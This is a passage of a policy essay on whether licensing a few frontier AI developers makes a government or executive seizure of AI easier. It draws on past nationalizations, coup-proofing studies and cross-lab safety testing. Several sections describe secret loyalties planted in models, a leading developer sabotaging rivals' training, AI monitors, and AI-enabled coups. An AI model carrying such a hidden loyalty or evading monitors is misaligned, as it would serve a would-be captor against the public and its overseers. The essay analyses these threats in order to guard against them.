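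The effect of the number of developers also depends on what the government wants. If it needs only one willing supplier, having more developers makes it easier to find one. Suppose each developer has an even chance of agreeing to help with an abusive surveillance programme, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one agrees is then 87.5 percent with three developers and 99.9 percent with ten.

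If each developer independently has a 50 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 12.5 percent with three developers and about 0.1 percent with ten. A president who wants to prevent anyone else from having comparable AI therefore faces much more resistance when there are more developers. Real companies do not decide independently. One company's refusal makes the contract more valuable to the others, but a public refusal may also encourage them to hold out. The Anthropic dispute resembles a case where the government needs only one company to comply, because the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. A coup that depends on exclusive access would come closer to requiring every developer's compliance.

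Having more developers probably protects better against a government that wants to control the whole frontier, while larger developers are better able to resist a particular order. An industry can have both. Licensing most increases the risk of government control if it leaves a few companies that are large enough to be useful to the president but too dependent on their permits to refuse him.

### The case for public ownership

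Private control also has dangers. If AI becomes powerful enough to determine who governs, leaving it with unelected chief executives is hard to defend. Voters can remove a government, but shareholders may be unable to remove a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes. A government-run developer could also put more effort into safety or public services than a company under pressure from investors.

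Governments also have an economic case for taking a stake in developers. They help pay for research, energy and computing, so the public can reasonably ask for some of the profits. Kalash suggests putting any government stake in a separate public wealth fund with limited or no voting rights. The fund would have no power over what models may say, and the company would get no protection from competition, liability or safety laws. He compares one possible version to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a share of returns on investments linked to the state's natural resources.

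Such a fund would spread the financial gains without giving officials much control. It would have no say in running the company, so it would do little about a chief executive who misused the company's systems. It could also make officials reluctant to punish a company whose profits they shared. A controlling stake would let the public replace the company's leaders, but it would bring the AI systems closer to the president's control. Supporters of public ownership therefore have to choose between more public control and less risk of the president taking control, unless they can give some of the public's control to institutions the president does not command.

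A lawful nationalization would begin with an act of Congress that provided compensation. Even then, officials would be seizing power illegitimately if they kept the systems after a court ordered their return, or used them to disable Congress, the courts or an election.

It can be hard to tell at the time whether a government is taking control lawfully. An emergency order might be lawful when the president issues it but become a pretext for keeping control when he refuses to end it. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know who can give the systems instructions, whether anyone independent of the president can read the logs, and whether the staff would obey a court instead of the White House. A law that settled these questions before a takeover would offer more protection than one that left them to the officials taking control.

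Public ownership also does not have to put every system in one organization. Congress could buy several developers and keep their staff, weights and computing separate, with boards whose members the president could not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so such boards might need an unusual legal design. Keeping the developers separate would also lose some of the savings that a merger might bring. But it would preserve several groups of people who could refuse an unlawful order, and an official who wanted control of all the systems would have to overcome each group.

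## Past nationalizations and the number of firms taken

If having few firms makes a takeover easier, governments should have taken over concentrated industries faster, or against less resistance, than fragmented ones. In the twentieth century, the British and American governments took over industries with as few as four main owners and as many as about 800. The table gives the time from the last legal step (royal assent for a British act, the president's order for an American takeover) to the day the state had control.

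| Industry | Firms taken | Legal basis | Time to control | Back in private hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio, 1917 | Every station | Radio Act of 1912 | About a day | 1920 |
| US railroads, 1917 | 532 properties | Army funding law of 1916 | 2 days | 1920 |
| US telephones, 1918 | AT&T and many small companies | Resolution of Congress | 9 days | 1919 |
| British coal, 1947 | About 800 | Act of Parliament | Under 6 months | 1994 |
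| British railways, 1948 | Four large, a few small | Act of Parliament | Under 5 months | 1990s |
| US railroads, 1950 | A long list | Army funding law of 1916 | 2 days | 1952 |
| British steel, 1951 | 80 | Act of Parliament | 15 months | From 1953 |
| US steel, 1952 | Owners of most mills | None | Hours | After 8 weeks |

The time a nationalization took was much more closely related to its legal basis than to the number of firms taken. Presidents who already had the power needed days at most, however many owners there were.

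### Railways, coal and steel in Britain

British railways seem to be the strongest example in support of the objection. Parliament merged more than a hundred companies into four with the Railways Act 1921, and a Labour government nationalized those four on January 1, 1948.

But the state had also controlled the railways before the merger. When Britain entered the First World War in August 1914, the government used an 1871 law to take control of the network, which still had more than a hundred companies. Wartime control persuaded many people that fewer companies would run the railways better. Ministers resisted calls for nationalization and chose the merger instead. The four companies then stayed in private ownership for 25 years. Their number was the same in 1947 as in 1923, so it can't explain the timing of nationalization. Labour had won a large majority in 1945 after promising to nationalize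 transport, fuel and steel.

The same majority took the coal mines a year before the railways, from about 800 companies, and every mine covered by the act changed hands on a single day. The state already owned the coal in the ground. Under an act of 1938, a state commission had acquired it in July 1942 for £66.45 million, which left the mining companies as its tenants. The number of owners did not slow the final step, because one act transferred all their holdings at once. This is a lawful example of the common-cause capture described in the earlier calculation.

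The large number of firms did slow the government down in road haulage. The act that nationalized the railways also covered long-distance road haulage, which had thousands of mostly small firms. The new transport commission had to work out which firms qualified and acquire them one by one, which took about three years. Having many owners therefore seems to give some protection when officials have to deal with each owner separately, but little when a law lets them avoid this.

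The Labour government took 80 of the principal steel companies, down from 107 in the first draft of its bill. About 2,000 smaller iron and steel companies stayed private, and each needed a licence to produce more than 5,000 tons. Labour could control the industry without owning all of it because the large companies made most of the steel.

The Conservatives opposed the steel takeover and won the election of October 1951, eight months after it took effect. They told the state corporation not to reorganize the industry, then sold all the companies except the largest. When Labour nationalized steel again in 1967, it took 14 companies and merged them, and they stayed in public ownership until 1988. Elections explain much of the difference in how long public ownership lasted. But separate companies with their own managers and accounts are easier to sell back than one merged corporation, so keeping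 companies separate may do more to help reverse a takeover than to prevent one.

### American railroads and telephones

The United States took over its railroads and its telephones within eight months of each other during World War I. The encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration, U.S* counts 532 railroad properties with 366,000 miles of track. President Wilson (1917) proclaimed control of "each and every system of transportation" in the continental United States at noon on December 28. The following July, he used almost the same wording to take over the telegraph and telephone systems.

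The telephone industry was far more concentrated. A memorandum in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* valued the property of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and that of all other telephone companies at no more than $400 million. Bell therefore owned about three-quarters of the industry's property by value, although Wisconsin alone had roughly a thousand independent operators.

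Concentration did not make the telephone takeover faster. Congress had authorized a wartime takeover of the railroads in 1916, but it had given Wilson no such power over telephones. According to Janson and Yoo's *The Wires Go to War* (2013), a congressman introduced the resolution granting it on June 27, 1918, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4, and Wilson signed it on July 16. Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, but he used it six days after signing, without a strike.

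Neither industry resisted much, partly because the government paid well. Many railroads were in financial trouble and welcomed the takeover, and the *Railway Administration Act* (1918) allowed the president to guarantee them an annual income. AT&T's attitude is less clear. According to company legend, its president, Theodore Vail, offered the telephones to Wilson, but a vice-president later testified that AT&T had never supported the takeover and that both congressional committees had refused to hear the company. Its contract with the government preserved its dividend of $8 a share and required the Treasury to cover any losses.

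One company did refuse to cooperate. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, ran the telephone, telegraph and undersea cable systems, and in December 1918 he ordered the Commercial Cable Company to combine its operations with those of its rival, Western Union. When it refused, he had Western Union's president run its cables. It kept resisting, so in March he stripped its officers and directors of any supervisory role and put one of his own board members in charge. State regulators won injunctions in ten states against his increases in telephone rates, but the Supreme Court later overturned them by eight votes to one.

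AT&T's dominance probably made the telephone system easier for the government to run. The Post Office had nobody who could manage a national network, so Burleson told the companies' officers and staff to stay in their jobs. By the end of 1918, he had handed daily operations to a board of industry executives. Janson and Yoo conclude that the takeover was closer to a change of management than a change of ownership. Railroad officers also usually stayed on as federal managers. A government that takes over an industry with one dominant firm gets a working organization along with the property, and something similar would be true of a leading AI developer.

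Burleson also pushed competing telephone companies to merge and approved 34 such consolidations. Here government control reduced the number of firms, much as wartime control in Britain led to the railway merger. Finding concentration and state control together therefore doesn't show which came first.

The government returned the telephone system to its owners at the end of July 1919. By then, customers were angry about higher rates, and the unions, the state regulators and the companies all wanted the government out. It returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. AT&T's position then grew much stronger. Its market share, about half in 1907, reached 80 percent by 1934, yet the federal government never took over the telephone system again, even in the Second World War. If concentration were the main cause of takeovers, AT&T should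 have been at greater risk of one in those later decades.

### Two seizures by Truman

During the Korean War, Harry Truman twice seized an industry to prevent a strike, and these two seizures are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. On August 25, 1950, he ordered the seizure of a long list of railroads, effective two days later, under the same 1916 law that Wilson had used (*Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, Truman 1950). The government kept formal control until 1952.

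On April 8, 1952, a few hours before steelworkers were due to walk out, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure. Congress had refused in 1947 to let presidents seize companies in labour disputes, and the government dismissed the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", according to the Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw.

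The companies obeyed under protest and sued, while their presidents stayed on as managers for the government. A district court ruled for the companies on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court heard the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, on May 12. On June 2 it ruled for the companies, six to three, as Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)* records. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress could authorize taking private property for public use, but the president could not do so on his own authority.

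If the objection were right, steel should have been easier to hold than the railroads, because it had far fewer important owners. The two seizures ended differently because their legal bases differed. Having few owners may even have helped the steel companies, since U.S. Steel, Bethlehem and the other large producers could afford some of the best lawyers in the country and got their case before the Supreme Court in less than five weeks. This fits the argument that large developers can fight an order better than small ones.

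However, *Youngstown* is a weaker barrier than it may seem. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only two of the six justices in the majority, Black and William O. Douglas, insisted that a president needs specific authority in the Constitution or a statute. A later court could accept a vaguer law as authority, especially if Congress had not already refused the power. The ruling also offers no protection once Congress has granted the power.

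### Two industries under licence

Unlike these industries, radio had a licensing system of the kind now under discussion for AI developers. The Radio Act of 1912 required stations to hold a federal licence, and every licence had to include a term that let the president close the station or take control of it in wartime. Wilson invoked this power on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War.

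The Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations and closed the rest. It also shut down the country's amateur operators, who had to certify that they had lowered their antennas and sealed their equipment. These thousands of scattered hobbyists were nothing like a concentrated industry, but they had no more protection than the large companies. After the war, the Navy asked Congress to make its control permanent, and Congress refused.

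Atomic energy began as a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. This was hardly a nationalization in the usual sense, because the government had paid for the industry during the war and there were no private atomic companies to take over. Congress wanted to keep the bomb under civilian federal control and its secrets within the country, and the number of firms played no part in the decision.

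In 1954 a new act let private companies own and operate reactors under licence, although the government owned the nuclear fuel until 1964. In this case licensing loosened the state's control and allowed the first private operators. An AI licence would probably have the opposite effect, since private developers already work without one. The atomic case is more useful as evidence that a state can give up a monopoly over a dangerous technology and rely on permits and inspection instead.

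The 1954 act kept the government's power to take over, but only after Congress declares a war or national emergency. The regulator can then suspend licences, recover nuclear material and order the operation of licensed plants, with compensation for the owners. The 1912 radio law let the president act without waiting for Congress. Whether an AI licence includes that requirement could easily matter more than whether three companies hold permits or ten.

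### How much the cases can settle

These takeovers are better explained by law and political will than by the number of firms. War made the American takeovers easier, but Britain nationalized coal, railways and steel in peacetime. The more concentrated industry was not easier to take over in either of the two comparisons that hold most other things constant, the 1917–18 takeovers and Truman's two seizures.

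This is still weak evidence against the objection, because nearly all the cases are industries that a government took over. Testing whether concentration raises the risk also requires data on industries that governments left alone. Suppose a country has 100 industries, ten of them concentrated, and the government takes over 30 percent of the concentrated ones and 10 percent of the others. It would take over three concentrated industries and nine fragmented ones. Someone who looked only at the takeovers would see that three-quarters involved fragmented industries and miss that concentration had tripled the risk. AT&T after 1919 is one example of a concentrated industry that the government left alone, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often governments take over concentrated industries.

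The industries also differ in ways unrelated to the number of owners. British coal had gone through decades of labour conflict, and the American railroads were close to breakdown in the winter of 1917. Eight other cases, perhaps from countries that nationalized their oil, could give a different impression.

Almost all of these takeovers were also lawful. They show how easily a government with a legislative majority can take an industry, but not how easily officials who have escaped their legal limits could capture one. Only the 1952 steel seizure comes close to such a capture, and Truman returned the mills when the Supreme Court ruled against him.

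### Where AI differs

A victory in court would help an AI developer much less than it helped the steel companies, unless a judge stopped the government before it got access to the developer's systems. The steel companies recovered what they had lost when they got their mills back, but a government that returned an AI developer's systems could keep a copy of the model weights, and outsiders might never know. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before the final ruling, which would be more than enough time to copy every frontier model in the country.

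Staff could give AI developers more protection from nationalization than the older industries had. Wilson, Burleson and Truman relied on existing managers and workers to keep things running, and mostly got their cooperation. AI researchers could leave more easily because their skills are in demand elsewhere, but that protection will shrink as AI does more of the research.

AI hardware would be easier to seize than the physical assets in any of the older takeovers except radio. Frontier systems run in a small number of very large data centres, and several developers may rent space from the same cloud company. A government could control much of the computing by taking those sites, without dealing with the developers. If ten developers all depended on three cloud companies, licensing only three of the developers would not change how many companies the government had to control to reach the hardware.

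## Rival developers as a check on one another

AI developers might do more to stop a government or a plotter from taking over a competitor than railway companies, which could do little to stop the takeover of another railway. AI developers can examine a competitor's models, publish what they find and supply customers who want to switch. Each of these checks depends on different conditions, and a licensing law can strengthen or weaken them without changing the number of developers.

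### What a captor would face

Suppose a chief executive plants a secret loyalty in his company's models while several other developers remain independent. Engineers at those companies know how a normally trained model behaves, and their own AI systems can run thousands of tests on his models. If his were the only advanced project, nobody outside it would know as much about creating or detecting such loyalties. Forethought adds that the project's own audit would be unreliable, because the AI systems doing it might share the loyalty.

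Rivals need access to run these tests. Anyone can query a commercial model, but its developer keeps private the weights, the training data and any systems it uses only internally. A loyalty in an internal research model could therefore go unexamined until it had spread to a product.

A rival that finds evidence against a competitor also needs people to believe it. The rival has a reason to look hard because it profits from the competitor's disgrace, but that same motive makes others doubt the result. The accusation would carry more weight if an independent laboratory could repeat the test. A regulator or court would still have to act on it. A company waiting for its own permit renewal also might not want to accuse the president's favourite supplier.

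The state can drop a compromised system only if another one can do the same job. The replacement also has to be cleared for classified networks and connected to the same equipment, and its developer needs enough computing power to take on the extra work. The Pentagon had such replacements when it excluded Anthropic, but an agency that had built everything around one model might need months to switch, which would be too slow in a coup.

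Rivals can also hire people who quit. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer there who refuses to help a plotter can usually find similar work. Trade-secret law limits what he can take with him, but his departure still deprives the plotter of labour and leaves a witness outside the company. This check weakens as AI replaces engineers.

The last check takes place while the systems are in use. Forethought suggests that several projects with similar capabilities could have their AI systems monitor each other in high-stakes settings. For example, a second developer's model could review a military system's planned actions and alert the human commander if any departed from his orders.

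### How close rivals have to be

The quality of the rivals can matter more than their number. Suppose each rival has an independent 30 percent chance of detecting a planted loyalty. Two rivals would both miss it 49 percent of the time, and nine would all miss it only 4 percent of the time. But if the nine were so far behind that each had a 5 percent chance, they would all miss it 63 percent of the time, which would make them a weaker check than the two.

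A law that cut the field from ten developers to three would therefore improve detection only if the two remaining rivals were much closer to the leader than the original nine had been. Requiring a permit does not by itself narrow that gap, so the permit's conditions would have to.

Rivals can provide some checks without being close to the leading developer. A company a year behind can still hire a whistleblower, and its model may be good enough to handle a ministry's correspondence. Detecting a sophisticated hidden loyalty in an AI model, or defending a network against the leader's hacking tools, would require a rival much nearer the frontier.

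That closeness could disappear once AI can do AI research. In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after full automation. A rival four months behind could then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The leader might also use its hacking ability to sabotage other developers' training runs or make their models secretly loyal to it.

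This is Davidson's forecast, and his colleagues are not all as confident in it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says its author has come to think it more likely that such an acceleration would be relatively muted. If so, rivals could remain useful as checks for much longer. If Davidson is right, ten developers could become one effective developer within months, even if no company closed and no regulator refused a permit.

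### Evidence from divided armies

Rulers have long tried something similar with soldiers, called counterbalancing. They keep several independent armed forces, such as a regular army, a presidential guard and a militarized police, so that none can seize power unopposed. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria built parallel armies from groups tied to them by family, tribe or sect, along with several security agencies that watched the army and each other. A parallel army only had to be strong enough to fight plotters near the capital, not to defeat the whole regular army.

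Those regimes lasted a long time, but that alone does not prove that counterbalancing protected them. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, examined which countries used it. They rated each country's underlying coup risk from the strength of its civil society, the legitimacy of its government and whether it had recently had a coup. They compared that risk with an index of the number of its military branches and the size of its paramilitary forces, using data on 124 countries from 1966 to 1986.

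The counterbalancing index, which ran from roughly −4 to 6, was about 0.3 points higher for each extra point of coup risk, and about 2.5 points higher in the most endangered countries than in the safest. Countries with many rival forces were therefore in more danger to begin with. A simple comparison of coup rates would make those forces look less effective than they were, just as comparing people who take heart medicine with people who don't would make the medicine look harmful.

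Statistical studies of dividing a military into rival organizations have given mixed results. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, note that most scholars believed the practice worked, but that a recent study by Jonathan Powell had found no evidence that it reduced coup attempts or their success. Powell measured the number of effective ground combat organizations, so his study is fairly direct evidence against assuming that more forces give more protection against coups.

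*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used new data on states' security forces and 16 case studies to examine coup attempts and their success separately. Attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces, but they were no less frequent. Creating a new security force was associated with higher odds of an attempt in the following year.

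De Bruin's explanation for the lower success rate is useful for AI. She found more support for the theory that some soldiers had a reason to resist than for the theory that plotters found it hard to coordinate with officers in separate forces, whom they seldom met. A presidential guard, for example, may resist because it can expect a new military regime to disband or demote it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book, reports that this threat of resistance was much more prominent than coordination problems in the 16 attempts she studied, of which 12 failed and 4 succeeded.

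De Bruin also found that coup attempts were more common in the year after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but she found no significant relationship for new presidential guards or militarized police. She thinks that new forces provoke attempts by angering the existing army, but she could not rule out that rulers create them because they already expect a coup.

She also found that coup attempts were more likely to escalate into civil war where an armed counterweight existed. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

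Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of a successful coup is 5 percent. If a new force cuts the success rate to 30 percent, that risk falls to 3 percent. But if the army's resentment of the new force doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, the risk is 6 percent that year and 3 percent in later years.

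Other researchers are more skeptical of the long-run benefits. In a review of De Bruin's book on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the reviewer doubts, based on his own research, that counterbalancing prevents coups, and he considers this view consistent with her findings. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing, a broader set of methods than counterbalancing, gives rulers time but leaves the general risk of a coup high.

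Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that rival developers make a seizure of power less likely to succeed, but little support to the idea that rivals deter attempts.

### Where the comparison with armies fails

AI companies probably have the same incentive to resist. Executives at a rival developer would expect someone who seized power to close their company, take its model weights or put his own people in charge, so the company would have a reason to oppose him even if it cared nothing for democracy.

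However, an AI company cannot shoot at plotters as a presidential guard can. It can go to court, alert the press, help the government defend its networks or refuse to supply the captor, but all of these depend on someone else being willing and able to use force. A company with hacking tools might attack the captor's systems directly, but this would usually be a crime and could start a conflict between AI systems that neither side could easily stop.

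A more serious difference is that counterbalancing protects whoever is in power. De Bruin's cases include Manuel Noriega's Panama, where separate forces affected the outcome of a coup attempt against a dictator. In an AI-enabled coup, the head of government may be the one seizing power. Neither forces that answer to him nor developers that depend on him for their permits would restrain him. The studies count attempts to remove a ruler, so they cannot show whether rival organizations stop a ruler from abolishing elections or ignoring the courts.

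The balance between armies also changes slowly, because a plotter cannot turn one division into fifty overnight. But a developer might make its AI systems far more capable in a few months or run many more copies of them, and a rival that had been strong enough to check it might then be too weak to do so.

Established democracies rarely rely on rival armies. In Belkin and Schofer's data for 1960 to 2000, the quarter of cases with the lowest underlying risk had 7 coups and coup attempts in 1,366 country-years, compared with 198 in 1,369 for the highest-risk quarter. Strong civil society and legitimate government seem to be the main protection against coups in the safest countries. Rival AI developers matter more if AI removes the need for the soldiers and officials who now refuse unlawful orders, because their refusal is one way civil society and legitimate government protect themselves.

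### When developers have tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that competitors can examine each other's models. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and in August both published the results. They used ordinary developer access, and each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models so that the tests could run.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with misuse, try to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions and whether it resisted manipulation, made false statements or schemed. Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions designed to expose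 false statements, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more errors.

The companies published findings that embarrassed both of them, so the exercise is good evidence that rivals will look for faults and report them. It is weak evidence that they would catch a captor, because neither company was looking for a model's loyalty to a person, and neither had the other's weights or training data. In the experiments described earlier, investigators who could only exchange text with a model mostly failed to find its hidden aim.

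The companies also took part voluntarily, and a chief executive with something to hide would refuse. WIRED reported earlier that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing and benchmarking, but a developer can withdraw that permission too.

A developer can sometimes test a rival's models without being invited to. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool that anyone can use, and reported results from running it on 14 models from several developers. A developer can test any model a rival sells this way, as long as the rival lets it open an account. It cannot test the rival's internal models, which someone plotting a coup would have most reason to use first.

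A licensing agency could require this practice. Each developer might have to let two competitors test its most capable internal model every six months, using the developer's own computers so that the weights never left its premises. Competitors would learn something about each other's methods, and developers would reasonably object. The agency could reduce the problem by limiting the testers' reports to safety and having a third party hold the detailed records.

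### Collusion, shared suppliers and shared flaws

Three developers could decide, without meeting in secret, that exposing each other was bad for all of them. If each knew something damaging about the others, each might keep quiet for fear of retaliation. A small group of companies that meets the same regulator every month, and wants the same things from it, has many chances to reach such an understanding. Newcomers would be more willing to break it, so a licence that keeps them out could weaken the check even if the three incumbents stayed equally capable.

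Ownership ties have a similar effect. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and supplies it with computing power, so Google has less to gain from exposing Anthropic than a competitor with no stake would. Someone who took control of a cloud provider could also cut off several developers at once, or copy their models, without taking over any of them.

Developers may also share flaws without knowing it, because they train on much of the same data and copy each other's methods. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

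These were ordinary errors, not planted loyalties, but the result undermines the detection example's assumption that rivals miss loyalties independently. Nine rivals with the same blind spot would detect little more than one would. If each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a loyalty, the chance that all nine missed it would be close to 70 percent instead of 4 percent.

Forethought identifies a less obvious version of this problem in the military. Several contractors might build drones, but if they all use the leading developer's AI to design them, that AI could plant the same weakness in every model. The buyer would then have a single point of failure despite using several suppliers. Rushed designs could also share a weakness by accident, since the AI might reuse the same software in many systems.

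### Buying military AI from several developers

Forethought proposes that the armed forces buy autonomous systems from several providers, so that no provider could stage a coup by subverting its own products. Under this approach, which it calls a balance of production, different AI projects would also supply the systems used to design and pilot the weapons. The Pentagon took a step in this direction with general-purpose AI in July 2025, when it awarded contracts with the same maximum value to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

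Licensing only a few developers is compatible with this arrangement as long as at least two or three have systems good enough for military use. The military also has to divide its purchases fairly evenly among them, because a loyalty built into a dominant supplier's systems would still affect most of the force.

Even dividing a country's autonomous weapons equally among developers might not prevent a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other forces did not intervene. A quarter of a country's autonomous weapons could likewise be enough if the rest stayed idle. Buying from four developers therefore protects the state only if the uncompromised systems have orders and commanders that would make them respond. De Bruin's finding about the incentive to resist supports this conclusion.

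Buying from several companies also does not restrain a person who commands all the weapons. A president who can give orders to every system does not need to subvert any supplier. Forethought therefore recommends that different systems report to different officers, or that several people approve orders to large groups of weapons. It also proposes an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Buying from more companies cannot replace these rules, which have to bind the commander.

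### Access, older weights and divided projects

Outside the military, the aim is to stop the leading developer from keeping its capabilities to itself. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Competitors, auditors and ordinary companies could then use systems nearly as good as the leader's own, and the leader could not charge monopoly prices. But the models would still run on computers the leader controlled, so it could monitor its opponents' queries, give them worse answers or cut them off on the day of a coup.

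If the leading developer sold the weights of its older models, other developers could keep them. In Forethought's version, the leader would have to sell other projects any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing of its best one. Effective computing treats better methods as equivalent to extra hardware, so a developer that doubles its efficiency doubles its effective computing.

Measuring the lead in effective computing matters because the rule then adjusts to sudden progress. If the leader's effective computing grows tenfold a year, the rule lets it stay about a year ahead. If automated research speeds growth up to tenfold a month, the leader has to sell models that are only a month old. A rule requiring the sale of all models more than a year old would let the gap become enormous during that rapid progress, when the gap matters most.

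Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3, not counting gains from better methods. A tenfold gap would be smaller, but still a large advantage. It is unknown whether rivals that far behind could detect a planted loyalty.

The rule has practical problems. The leader knows the most about its own effective computing and has a strong incentive to underreport it, so an agency would need access to its training records. Buyers would need enough hardware to run the models. Each sale would also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen, and the weights would be only as safe as the buyer with the weakest security could keep them. Restricting sales to licensed developers would limit that danger, so this is one of the few anti-capture measures that a licence could make easier.

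If older models carried a secret loyalty, selling them would spread it too. Buyers would at least have the weights, so they could look for the loyalty in ways that customers with ordinary access cannot. They would be wise not to rely on a purchased model to audit the company that made it.

A more drastic option is to divide the work between one project and several private companies. The project would do pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of training, and test the resulting models for safety. The companies would then adapt the models, build products from them and compete to sell access. The project could not sell products, and Forethought suggests that rules could also keep it out of activities such as political lobbying and buying media companies.

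Companies would compete for customers under this design, but they would all build on models from one project. A loyalty planted in pre-training could reach every product, and the project's leaders would still get the strongest models first. This design is better than a single project that also sells everything, but probably worse at preventing capture than three licensed developers that each train their own models. A country could combine the two approaches by licensing two or three pre-training projects and requiring each to supply several sellers.

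Governments could also divide control of a single project. Forethought proposes an international project, modelled on the satellite organization Intelsat, that would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training elsewhere in the member countries. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut them down. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

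An American president could not lawfully deploy such a system alone. But a model has to be decrypted in some usable form before it can run, so dividing the stored weights protects a working copy in an American data centre less. The other members' shutdown switches would matter more, though the proposal's author concedes that the United States might not accept them. The author tentatively favours an international project but worries that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development.

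Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under the law of their host country, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Many investors, including foreign governments that might retaliate, would then have a reason to oppose a seizure. Their shares would entitle them to profits and perhaps votes, but not to a copy of the model. A company with ten million shareholders still has one chief executive and one set of weights, so wide ownership would need to be combined with the other measures.

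### Could a powerful developer ignore the terms?

Forethought doubts that rules could restrain a single project once it became very powerful. It calls market mechanisms and similar checks "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse than actual competition. The same worry applies to a licensed developer that pulls far ahead. Its lawyers could delay a compulsory sale for a year, and by then it might be strong enough to refuse openly.

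The measures differ in how easily the leader, or a president allied with it, could undo them.

| Measure | What others hold | How a captor could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Several military suppliers | Working systems already in use | Cancel contracts over months or years |
| Cheap access | Permission to use the leader's model | Cut off access immediately |
| Sale of older weights | Their own copies | Refuse new sales, or seize the old copies |
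| Divided project | Products based on one source | Stop supplying new models |
| International control | Votes and shutdown switches | Seize the data centres on home soil |

The best answer to Forethought's worry is to give rivals things they can keep before any developer gets far ahead. A competitor that already has last month's weights does not need the leader's cooperation next month, although its copy will lose value as the leader improves. An army that already uses three suppliers can stop using one. Cheap access to the leader's models may be useful in normal times, but it offers much less protection against someone who seizes control of the leader.

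If Congress gave the leading developer a year to sell its weights, a chief executive who was already considering a seizure of power would have a reason to act before the deadline. Coup attempts are more common after rulers create new forces, which suggests a similar risk, though the pattern may have other causes. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), a study of how dictators divide their forces without provoking retaliation, also draws on research that finds timing essential. If the terms applied from the first permit, while the leading developers were still closely matched, nobody would face a sudden loss that they might act to prevent.

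Enforcement should also not depend on one official. If only a licensing agency can demand a sale, a president can tell it to exempt a favoured developer. Congress could write the duty into law and let competitors sue to enforce it. They would have the money and the motive, but the leader's advantage might grow before a court ruled. It would be faster to have developers deposit each new model's weights with an independent custodian before they could use the model widely. The custodian would release the weights when the legal condition was met. It would need excellent security, because it would hold several developers' models in one place.

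None of this would stop a government that seized the leading developer, its competitors and the custodian with the same order. A copy held by an allied government could survive such a seizure, but that government would have to protect it from thieves and from its own leaders.

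## Monitoring and securing a few developers

Rival developers can check one another only if several of them remain. Supporters of licensing rely more on three protections that should improve with fewer developers: stronger security, closer inspection and less pressure to race. Each would lower p, the chance in the earlier calculation that a given developer is captured.

### What shrinks when there are fewer developers

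A company's attack surface is everything an intruder could use to get in, such as its login systems, software, buildings, suppliers and staff. Licensing fewer developers means there are fewer security systems to defend, but not necessarily fewer people.

Suppose each developer has five critical security systems and the whole industry has 6,000 employees with sensitive access, however many companies employ them. Going from ten developers to three cuts the number of security systems from 50 to 15, but a spy could still try to bribe any of 6,000 people. Each bribe could also be worth more, because it might give access to a third of the country's frontier capability instead of a tenth.

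Forethought expects that better security at a single Western project would shut out many weaker attackers, but that the larger prize would give China more reason to try harder, which it has the resources to do. Merging projects is therefore more likely to reduce the number of groups that can steal a model than to stop China from stealing one. Licensing three developers instead of ten should have a similar but smaller effect.

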